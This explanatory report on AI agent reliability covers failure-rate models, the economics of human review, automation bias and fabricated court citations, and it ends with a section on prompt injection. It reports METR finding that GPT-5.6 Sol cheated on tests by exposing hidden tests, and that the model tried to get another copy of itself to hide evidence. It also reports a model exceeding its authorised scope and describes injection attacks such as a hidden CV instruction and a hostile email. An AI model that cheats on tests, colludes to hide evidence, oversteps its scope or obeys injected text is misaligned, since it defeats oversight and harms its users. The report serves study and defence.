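where h is the 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with even odds on a day's work has a 25% chance of getting through two such days. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of 0.32h, about a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is one sixty-ninth of it, and each further "nine" of reliability divides the horizon by another ten.

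The reasoning behind the model is that errors compound. If a task requires every step to succeed and each has a 99% chance, the agent completes 82% of 20-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. This assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent can't repair earlier mistakes. People seem to do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. The humans in METR's study succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on twelve-hour tasks, compared with a predicted 6% or so. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting their errors, but the figures also mix people of different ability, which would produce a similar pattern.

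A second agent that checks the first won't necessarily stop errors from being passed on. If each missed 10% of the errors independently, only 1% would get past both. But *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents running on the same model strongly tended to fail together, so multiplying their error rates underestimates how many errors get past both.

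In Ord's model, each doubling of the 50% horizon roughly halves the failure rate on a short job of fixed length, so a tenfold reduction takes a little over three doublings. The Princeton team similarly expects each additional nine of reliability to be about as hard as the last. If both are right, an agent's reliability on a fixed job would improve at a steady pace, but the last few nines would take several generations of models.

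Claude Opus 4.5 fits the constant-failure-rate model badly. On METR's original set of tasks, it had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, whereas the model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. METR's own curve can fit the wider gap because its slope, β, is adjustable. On that curve, the 50% horizon is 4^(1/β) times the 80% horizon (Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). The two horizons for Opus 4.5 differ by a factor of 10.7, which implies a β of about 0.58. With a slope this shallow, the agent completes a fair number of very long tasks but still fails some short ones.

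Differences in difficulty between tasks can produce a shallow curve even if the failure rate within each task is constant. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and sixteen hours on the other half. Its 50% horizon over the whole set is about three hours and its 80% horizon is about 40 minutes. The ratio between them is 4.5, compared with 3.1 for a constant failure rate on equally difficult tasks. The difficult tasks shorten the 80% horizon, while the easy ones keep the overall success rate near 50% over a wide range of task lengths.

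Ord changed his mind about constant failure rates after Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a curve that allows the rate to change during a task. For every model, the fitted rate fell as the task went on. Ord points out in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that this would make agents better on very long tasks than his model predicts but worse on short ones, so their 99% horizons would be even shorter. A steeper fall than other agents had would have explained Opus 4.5's wide gap, but its rate fell about as steeply as theirs. This puzzled Ord, who thought there might be too little data on any single model.

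Zhao argues that the curve can't show a falling rate. Any of METR's curves with a β of 1 or less could come from a set of tasks that each have a constant failure rate, as in the example of the two half-lives. Researchers need repeated runs of the same task to tell the explanations apart. If the failure rate per minute is constant, completing a task four times in a row is as hard as completing one task four times as long, so the horizon for four successes should be shorter by a factor of four. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4. According to Zhao, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian also found that the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

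On METR's tasks, then, agents resemble the first invoice agent more than Ord's original model would suggest. But the weak discrimination scores suggest that agents often can't predict which tasks they will fail. Zhao also claims that for some models the failure rate rises during a task, but this is less well supported. The claim rests on assumptions that can't be tested with METR's data, and on METR's newer set of tasks it depends on how METR obtained the human working times.

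None of this yields a usable 99% horizon. For Opus 4.5, the constant failure rate gives about four minutes and METR's curve gives about seven seconds. The seven-second figure shouldn't be taken literally, but both figures come from published methods, and they differ by a factor of more than 35. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Hamilton adds that curves like METR's approach 100% success as tasks get shorter, whereas even the best systems have some rate of random error. If that rate is 1%, a longer 50% horizon won't raise reliability on an invoice to 99.9%.

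### Success by forbidden means

All of these measures depend on knowing which runs succeeded. METR (2026) couldn't determine this for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task rules out. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

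| How METR treats cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the first figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The last figure would be nearly seven working weeks. Its interval is enormous because leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it thinks the model's real ability is not far beyond its competitors'.

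Counting a cheating run as a failure makes sense for measuring reliability, but it may understate capability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it without cheating. The figure a company should use depends on what it counts as failure. Pan and colleagues argue that failure has to include unacceptable methods as well as wrong results. If an invoice agent makes the accounts balance by inventing an entry, a test that checks only the total would pass it.

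A lower rate of cheating in later models would be encouraging, but it could mean either that they behave better or that they have learned to avoid detection. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. If future models appeared to misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It says that tests before release can't rule this out, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

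In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. GPT-6.1 may not have overstepped more often than earlier models, since OpenAI may have applied a stricter standard. But even if the rate of violations per action stayed the same, more jobs would contain a violation as agents took on longer ones. If an agent oversteps once in every 1,000 actions, about 2% of its 20-action jobs will contain a violation, compared with 39% of its 500-action jobs. To keep the risk per job constant, the rate per action would have to fall about as fast as the jobs grow.

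## What does human review cost, and what does it catch?

A person who checks an AI system's work costs money on every item and catches only some of the errors. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how common the errors are and how much damage each one does. Let e be the share of items that contain an error, d the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, L the average loss from an error that gets through, and c the cost of one check. Review then pays when

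e × d × L > c

To illustrate the rule with invented figures, suppose an invoice agent makes a serious mistake on 2% of invoices and each mistake costs the company $5,000. A clerk's review costs $40 per invoice and catches 60% of the mistakes. Of 1,000 invoices, 20 contain a serious mistake and the clerk catches 12. Reviewing all 1,000 costs $40,000 and saves $60,000, so each $40 check saves $60 on average.

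| Error rate | Detection rate | Loss per error | Saved per check | Worth $40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | $5,000 | $60 | Yes |
| 1% | 60% | $5,000 | $30 | No |
| 2% | 60% | $50,000 | $600 | Yes |
| 1% | 60% | $50,000 | $300 | Yes |
| 2% | 30% | $5,000 | $30 | No |

If a better model halves the error rate, the company should stop checking the $5,000 invoices. The agent would still get ten in every 1,000 badly wrong, but those losses would cost less than paying the clerk to check. At $50,000 per mistake, the error rate would have to fall below about 0.13% before dropping the checks saved money. As models improve, review therefore stops being worth its cost for small payments long before it does for large ones, and a company that uses each new model for bigger jobs may need as much review as before.

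In the last row, the clerk no longer checks carefully. The check is worth as little as it was with the better model, but 14 of the 20 mistakes get through instead of 8. The two problems may also occur together, because a clerk who finds a mistake in every 80 or so invoices has much more reason to stay alert than one who finds a mistake in every 800.

For many kinds of work, $40 is too low an estimate of the cost of a review. Experts in OpenAI's GDPval study took 109 minutes on average to review a deliverable, which would cost $109 at $60 an hour. If reviewers catch 60% of serious errors and each missed one costs $5,000, a review at that price saves money only when more than 3.6% of deliverables contain a serious error.

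### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

A company can do better than checking everything or nothing if it knows which items are most likely to be wrong. This is called selective review, and it depends on discrimination, the agent's tendency to be less confident when it is wrong. Suppose the company has 10,000 invoices with 200 mistakes, 160 of them among the 1,000 invoices the agent is least confident about. Checking only those 1,000 invoices costs $40,000 and saves $480,000. Checking all 10,000 costs $400,000 and saves $600,000, so selective review leaves the company $240,000 better off. Checking one of the other 9,000 invoices would cost $40 and save only about $13 on average.

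The agent was confident about the remaining 40 mistakes, so they go out unchecked. That is acceptable if they cost $5,000 each. But a skilful forgery of a familiar supplier's invoice looks like an easy case, and it may be for a large sum. If the 40 mistakes cost $50,000 each, the company loses $2 million, and checking the other 9,000 invoices would have saved about $133 per check. The agent's confidence doesn't measure how much a mistake would cost, so a sensible company also sends large or unusual payments to a person, however confident the agent is.

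Agents' confidence scores may not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough for the favourable version of this example. GPT-5.5 had a discrimination score of 0.72 on customer-service tasks. If the confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, an agent with that score would make only about 31% of its mistakes on the tenth of invoices it was least confident about. Checking only that tenth would gain the company about $146,000 after costs, less than the $200,000 it would gain by checking every invoice.

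### Review when output doubles

Software companies have unusually good records of review because their systems log every change and who approved it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools.

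By April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. AI probably didn't cause the whole rise. He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same month and estimate that AI use raised a developer's output by about 46%. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

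Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the number per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by people fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share, down from about 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at around half. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and almost all the extra reviews were approvals without comment. Some of those approvals surely followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

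Review also became a larger part of the cost of a change. AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. The company spent $856 per developer on the coding agent Claude Code in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. The same $19 would pay for 19 minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour.

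The company's quality measures didn't get worse. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, though there were many more of them because the number of changes tripled. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. Perhaps the reviews that people stopped doing had caught few serious errors, in which case the company was right to drop them. Or the AI reviewers may have caught the errors instead, or the errors may not have surfaced yet. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain.

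The decline is less clear in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few very prolific contributors may account for it. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that a person and an AI system produced together closed without an explicit review. People with little ownership of the code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The pattern was the reverse for changes that people wrote without AI.

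### From more code to more products

Review is only one of the human steps between a piece of code and a product that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and work on it together. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. Together, autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone raised commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases rose by only 30%. App stores received more new apps, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase.

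Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next step, which means that extra code does little to make up for a shortage of human work. In a simplified version of their model with one step and equal weights, output is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code and H the human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. The human effort here includes deciding what to build and preparing a launch as well as reviewing, so faster review alone might not release the rest of the gain. The bottleneck would also loosen if AI systems took over more of the later steps, as Demirer and colleagues acknowledge. Weak demand, or the time people take to discover new apps, could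 explain the flat usage figures.

METR timed whole tasks, including the time developers spent checking and repairing AI-written code. In its first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI tools were allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The trial didn't measure how much of the extra time went into review.

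In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) worked with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones on more than 800 tasks. With AI allowed, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part for the same reason. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to record. The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools, but METR doesn't have a reliable figure to replace it.

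### What people catch

None of this work measures the detection rate directly. The closest evidence comes from experiments that compare people, AI systems and the two together on the same task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better on its own, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations.

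The result depended largely on which of the two was better. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were more accurate than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was more accurate. One research team ran the same experiment on different tasks and got both outcomes. When classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it.

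The review rule above leaves out this kind of harm, because it assumes that a reviewer never spoils correct work. If the reviewer wrongly changes a share f of the correct items and each such change costs L′, review pays when

e × d × L − (1 − e) × f × L′ > c

If the clerk in the first invoice example wrongly changed 1% of the correct invoices, at a cost of $5,000 per error, the harm would average $49 per check and leave only $11 of the $60 saving. Delaying a correct invoice usually costs far less than $5,000, but overruling a correct diagnosis may not.

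If the pattern holds for today's agents, giving a person the final say will lower average accuracy in more and more kinds of work as the models overtake their reviewers. It may not hold, because about 85% of the results come from tasks in which people chose between fixed answers, and all the experiments predate current agents. Tasks that involved creating something showed a gain of 0.19 over the better of the two working alone, but there were so few results that this could be due to chance. Average accuracy also counts all errors equally, so a reviewer who lowers it slightly might still be worth paying if they catch the most expensive mistakes.

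### Automation bias and loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

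| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If we use the last column as the detection rate in the first invoice example, a $40 check saves about $46 with a very experienced reviewer and $20 with an inexperienced one. These rates may not apply to ordinary work. The radiologists would probably have misread some of the 12 images without any suggestion. Few clinics would keep a tool that was wrong 30% of the time, and such frequent errors might make people more alert than a better system would.

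A warning may not stop reviewers from following wrong AI advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, did so even though they knew the system was unreliable. Reviewers can also recognise the right answer and still act on the wrong one. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which trainee doctors in breast imaging sometimes categorised an image correctly despite a wrong AI estimate. In 19.4% of those cases, they still changed the patient's management to fit the estimate.

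People also reject AI suggestions that are correct. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that doctors examining patients' gullets for Barrett's oesophagus disregarded a correct AI suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong in 16% of cases. Correct suggestions led them to fix a wrong first decision in only 8.3%. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical could therefore lead them to accept fewer wrong suggestions but reject more correct ones.

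Reviewers might also catch a smaller share of errors over the years if they no longer do the work themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?* covers a study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence on loss of skill inconsistent, since a prospective trial found that doctors neither gained nor lost skill. Similarly, accounts clerks who have only ever approved an agent's entries might not be able to tell when one is wrong.

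### Fabricated citations in court filings

Language models sometimes invent court cases or quotations that look genuine, and lawyers have filed them. Checking whether a case exists is one of the easiest kinds of review, because a reviewer can search for it in a legal database, yet courts keep finding fabricated citations. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that the database held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal software vendor, reports that the database listed 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

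The count has tripled in less than ten months, but it isn't an error rate. More people may be using AI for legal work, and judges may have become better at noticing the errors. Many entries concern people who represented themselves, so they aren't failures of professional review, but others clearly are. The National Law Review's *Don’t Let Your Lawyer’s AI Problem Become Yours* describes a federal prosecutor with 30 years' experience who resigned in March 2026 after filing an AI-drafted brief with fabricated quotations.

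A trademark dispute in New York, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, brought one of the harshest penalties. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) recounts that 14 of the 60 cases in the defence lawyer's brief didn't exist. When the judge demanded an explanation, the lawyer's reply contained another false citation, and so did a later draft brief. The lawyer said he had put the first brief through three rounds of AI review, but he had never checked the citations himself. In February 2026 the judge found that he had acted in bad faith and entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case. In October the court ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs personally.

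Under the review rule, he should have checked the citations. If each lookup takes five minutes and a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour, checking all 60 would have cost $1,500. A lookup catches nearly all fabricated cases, so the fee award alone would justify that cost if the chance that the brief contained one was more than about 4%. The real chance was probably much higher. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which specialised legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they look up real documents before answering. Newer tools may do better.

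The rule assumes that whoever does the check also bears the loss if it is skipped. A lawyer who skips it saves time on every brief, but the client may lose the case and the other side has to search for cited decisions that don't exist. Fining the lawyer shifts some of the loss to the person who can prevent it. A company has a similar problem if it pays its clerks by the number of invoices they approve.

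### Better interfaces and sampling audits

One response to poor detection is to change what reviewers see. Vaccaro and colleagues found that two popular approaches, showing reviewers the AI's reasons or its confidence, made no significant difference on average. Dividing the task in advance, so that the AI does only the parts it is better at, looks more promising, but only three of the 106 experiments tried it, and their average gain of 0.22 could be due to chance.

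Reviewers can also record their own decision before they see the AI's. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision. A hospital can then count how often the AI's result led a clinician to abandon a correct decision, as well as how often it led one to fix an error. But the reviewer has to do the work from scratch. If an accounts clerk codes each invoice before seeing the agent's version, the company saves no labour, so this method is more practical for a sample, or for decisions where a mistake is very expensive.

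A good interface can also make each check cheaper, even if the clerk catches no more errors. If the screen shows the agent's entry beside the line of the scanned invoice it came from, the clerk may need only a quarter of the time. A check would then cost $10 and save $30 on average at the 1% error rate, so review would be worthwhile again.

Sampling audits save money by checking fewer items. An auditor who looks at 40 random payments a month, at $40 each, costs $1,600, compared with more than $33,000 for checking a month's share of 10,000 a year. Such an audit can take months to reveal that the agent has become unreliable. With a 2% error rate and 60% detection, the chance of finding at least one mistake in a month's sample is

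1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.6)⁴⁰ ≈ 38%

Showing that an agent rarely makes mistakes takes much longer. To be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.1%, an auditor who never misses a mistake would need to check about 3,000 invoices in a row without finding an error. Auditors who catch only 60% of mistakes would need to check about 5,000, which would cost $200,000. The company can estimate how many mistakes its auditors catch by planting a few known ones.

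He and colleagues advise software companies to plan their reviewers' capacity as carefully as their developers' output. They recommend setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, and keeping a record of the code that people no longer read. Late in the study period, the company they studied began approving some changes automatically. Without a record of unread code, it would be hard to tell whether a later fault came from code that a person had approved.

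### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can read every item for very little money, and by the review rule it doesn't have to be good to be worth using. At a 2% error rate and a $5,000 loss, one that misses half the errors still saves $50 per check. It also reduces the value of the human check that follows, because fewer errors are left to find. If the AI reviewer misses a share m of the errors and the person catches 60% of those, the human check saves

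0.02 × m × 0.6 × L

With a loss of $5,000, this is less than $40 unless the AI reviewer misses more than two-thirds of the errors. With a loss of $50,000, the human check is worth keeping if the AI reviewer misses more than about 7% of them. Even a mediocre AI reviewer could therefore justify dropping many routine human checks, but for expensive mistakes its miss rate has to be low and well measured.

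Few studies have measured how often AI reviewers pass bad work. He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate AI code reviewers. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge of freelance work passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.3%. Even if the judge passed every project that people accepted, it must also have passed at least about 12% of the ones they rejected. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.8 gives at least about 11%. These figures come mostly from multimedia work, which current AI systems are bad at inspecting. AI reviewers seem to do better with a precise checklist. Mercor's checker agreed with human experts on 98.5% of its test judgements about office work, though an expert had already written down what a correct answer must contain.

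The AI judge of freelance work agreed with people's verdicts on older models but was too lenient with newer ones, so a company can't assume that the miss rate it measures this year will hold for the next model. It would have to keep paying people to check some of the work the AI reviewer passes, if only to find out how much it misses.

The author and the reviewer may also make the same errors. In experiments that Pan and colleagues cite, agents running on the same model tended to fail together. Suppose the author gets 2% of invoices wrong. A reviewer that misses 10% of those errors leaves 0.2% of invoices wrong, but one that tends to make the same mistakes as the author and misses 60% leaves 1.2% wrong. A company that tests its reviewer on another system's errors could greatly underestimate the miss rate. Using a different model for the review should help, but models trained on much of the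 same text may still share some errors.

The errors that survive an AI review may also be harder for people to catch, because they already looked right to one reader. A note that the AI reviewer approved the work could add to automation bias. If the person's detection rate fell from 60% to 30%, the human check on a $50,000 risk would pay for itself only if the AI reviewer missed more than about 13% of the errors. The company might then drop the human check, even though more of the AI reviewer's misses would reach its customers.

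AI review failed in two of the court cases, though they are in the record only because it failed. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* relied on three rounds of AI review. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes the other case, in Louisiana, where a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in the first draft of a brief that a lawyer had written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven fabricated or misrepresented quotations, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

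A search of a case database catches this kind of error better than another language model does, because it doesn't invent cases. Ordinary software can likewise compare the bank details on an invoice with those the company has on file. These checks cost little, and their mistakes are mostly unrelated to the agent's, but they cover only what a lookup can settle. A lawyer still has to read a real case to see whether it supports the argument, and somebody has to know whether the goods on the invoice arrived.

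## Why are AI agents open to prompt injection, and can it be cured?

Language models can't reliably tell their owner's instructions from those a stranger has put in an email or on a web page, and nobody has found a complete cure. Training has made attacks on the best models much less likely to succeed. On one widely used set of attacks, an attacker now has about a 2% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts. Ordinary software around a model can also limit the harm a hijacked agent does, though the limits rule out some of the work that companies most want agents to do.

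### Instructions and data in one stream of text

Suppose a company's program asks a language model to summarise each supplier's email in one sentence. A supplier with a sense of humour ends a delivery notice by asking readers to answer in rhyme. The program and the model then handle the email in three steps:

1. The program joins the company's instruction and the supplier's email into one text, usually with markers to show where each part begins.
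2. It converts the text into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
3. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the sequence and repeats this until the summary is complete.

Every token in the sequence can influence the next one, whoever wrote it. The summary will probably be plain, because the developer trained the model to put the company's instruction first, and the markers help. But both only change the probabilities. Nothing in the three steps prevents the supplier's request from working as an instruction, so the summary will occasionally rhyme.

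A rhyming summary is harmless, but the invoice agent reads its mail in the same way, so an attacker can email it a request for a payment.

A direct injection comes from the person using the system, such as a customer who tries to talk a shop's chatbot out of its rules. An indirect injection comes from somebody who has no access to the system but puts instructions in material the system will later read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on a browser agent that a user has asked to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent reads a malicious email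 in the inbox and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI found this attack in its own testing and trained the agent against it.

Indirect injection is the bigger problem for office work, because the user is usually honest but incoming mail may contain malicious instructions. It is also harder to resist. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of direct attempts by OpenAI's automated attacker worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 3.77% of attempts in OpenAI's indirect tests. One likely reason is that legitimate documents often contain requests too. For example, an invoice may include requests for payment within 30 days and for a reference number on the transfer, and an agent that ignored every request in an invoice would be useless.

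Programmers have largely solved a similar problem, called SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. An online shop might build a command by pasting a customer's search text into a line of SQL. A customer who types SQL instead of a product name can then change what the command does. Attackers have used this trick for nearly 30 years to read or alter entire databases.

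Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the customer's text separately to fill the blank. By then the command is fixed, so the database can only treat the text as a value to look up, whatever it contains.

David C thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads experienced programmers to expect the same kind of fix. Inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever ‘next token’", with no separate category for data. He concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. Unlike a database, which can look up a product name without understanding it, a model also has to interpret an email to be useful.

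### How to read an attack success rate

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts, the safeguards in use, and whether the attacker could adapt to them. If an attacker makes n independent attempts and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 14% over 15 attempts and 63% over 100. This is pass@k applied to the attacker, and it is the right measure because the attacker needs only one success and sending another email takes almost no effort.

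Real attack attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks got past the model's safeguards 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. The gap suggests that some situations are much easier to attack than others, just as agents always fail some of METR's tasks and always pass others.

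Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of working in one company's workflow and no chance in nine others. The average is again 1%, but a hundred attempts on each workflow would break only the vulnerable one, and that company can expect a break-in within a few dozen attempts. A company can't tell from the average rate whether its own workflow is the vulnerable one.

Attacks adapted to a particular defence can succeed far more often than a fixed list of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues retested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. The inventors of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues used automated search and human testers to tailor attacks to each defence, and succeeded more than 90% of the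 time against most of them. The inventors had mostly tested against existing attacks, but a real attacker can study a defence before choosing how to get round it. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* also warns that tests with fixed attacks create a false sense of security.

Safeguards and the type of work can affect how often prompt injection succeeds as much as the model does. VentureBeat reports that all 200 injection attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed, even without safeguards. The same model did much worse when it operated a computer through the screen. The table adds VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent. All these figures come from Anthropic's own tests, with the models' extended reasoning switched on.

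| Model and task | Attempts | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | 1 | 17.8% | Not given |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, browsing | 1 | 31.5% | 0.5% |

A company that runs Opus 4.8 in its own browser software, without Anthropic's safeguards, should expect a rate closer to 31.5% than to 0.5%. But a company that uses a model only for coding may be much safer than the model's headline figure indicates.

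### Rates for current models

Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents, and it uses the successful attacks to test new models. Because the attacks are reused, they aren't adapted to the model being tested. The figures below are the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Publisher of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic |
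| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% or 27.0% | Anthropic or OpenAI |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | Gray Swan |

*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures. The Gemini and Nemotron figures are from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which describes a tracker that Gray Swan launched late in 2026. In that tracker, Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 5.5, came close behind the two Gemini models. OpenAI's figures are from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and come from a test that used 1,810 attacks with Astra's safeguards on.

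The ranking is only approximate. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's comparison and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so the two companies probably used different attacks or settings. The half-point gap between Opus 5 and the Gemini models is therefore meaningless, but the gap between those models and Nemotron is far too large to be explained by how the test was run.

Gray Swan is more independent than a developer that grades its own model, but it sells security testing and works with the companies it ranks. It says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps test items private so that developers can't train on them. Claims from security vendors with less outside involvement are useful mainly as leads. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and the company advertises it as the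 only known benchmark whose attacks work on Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's 2.5% for the same model contradicts that claim, though PromptArmor could still be right that long tasks give attackers more openings.

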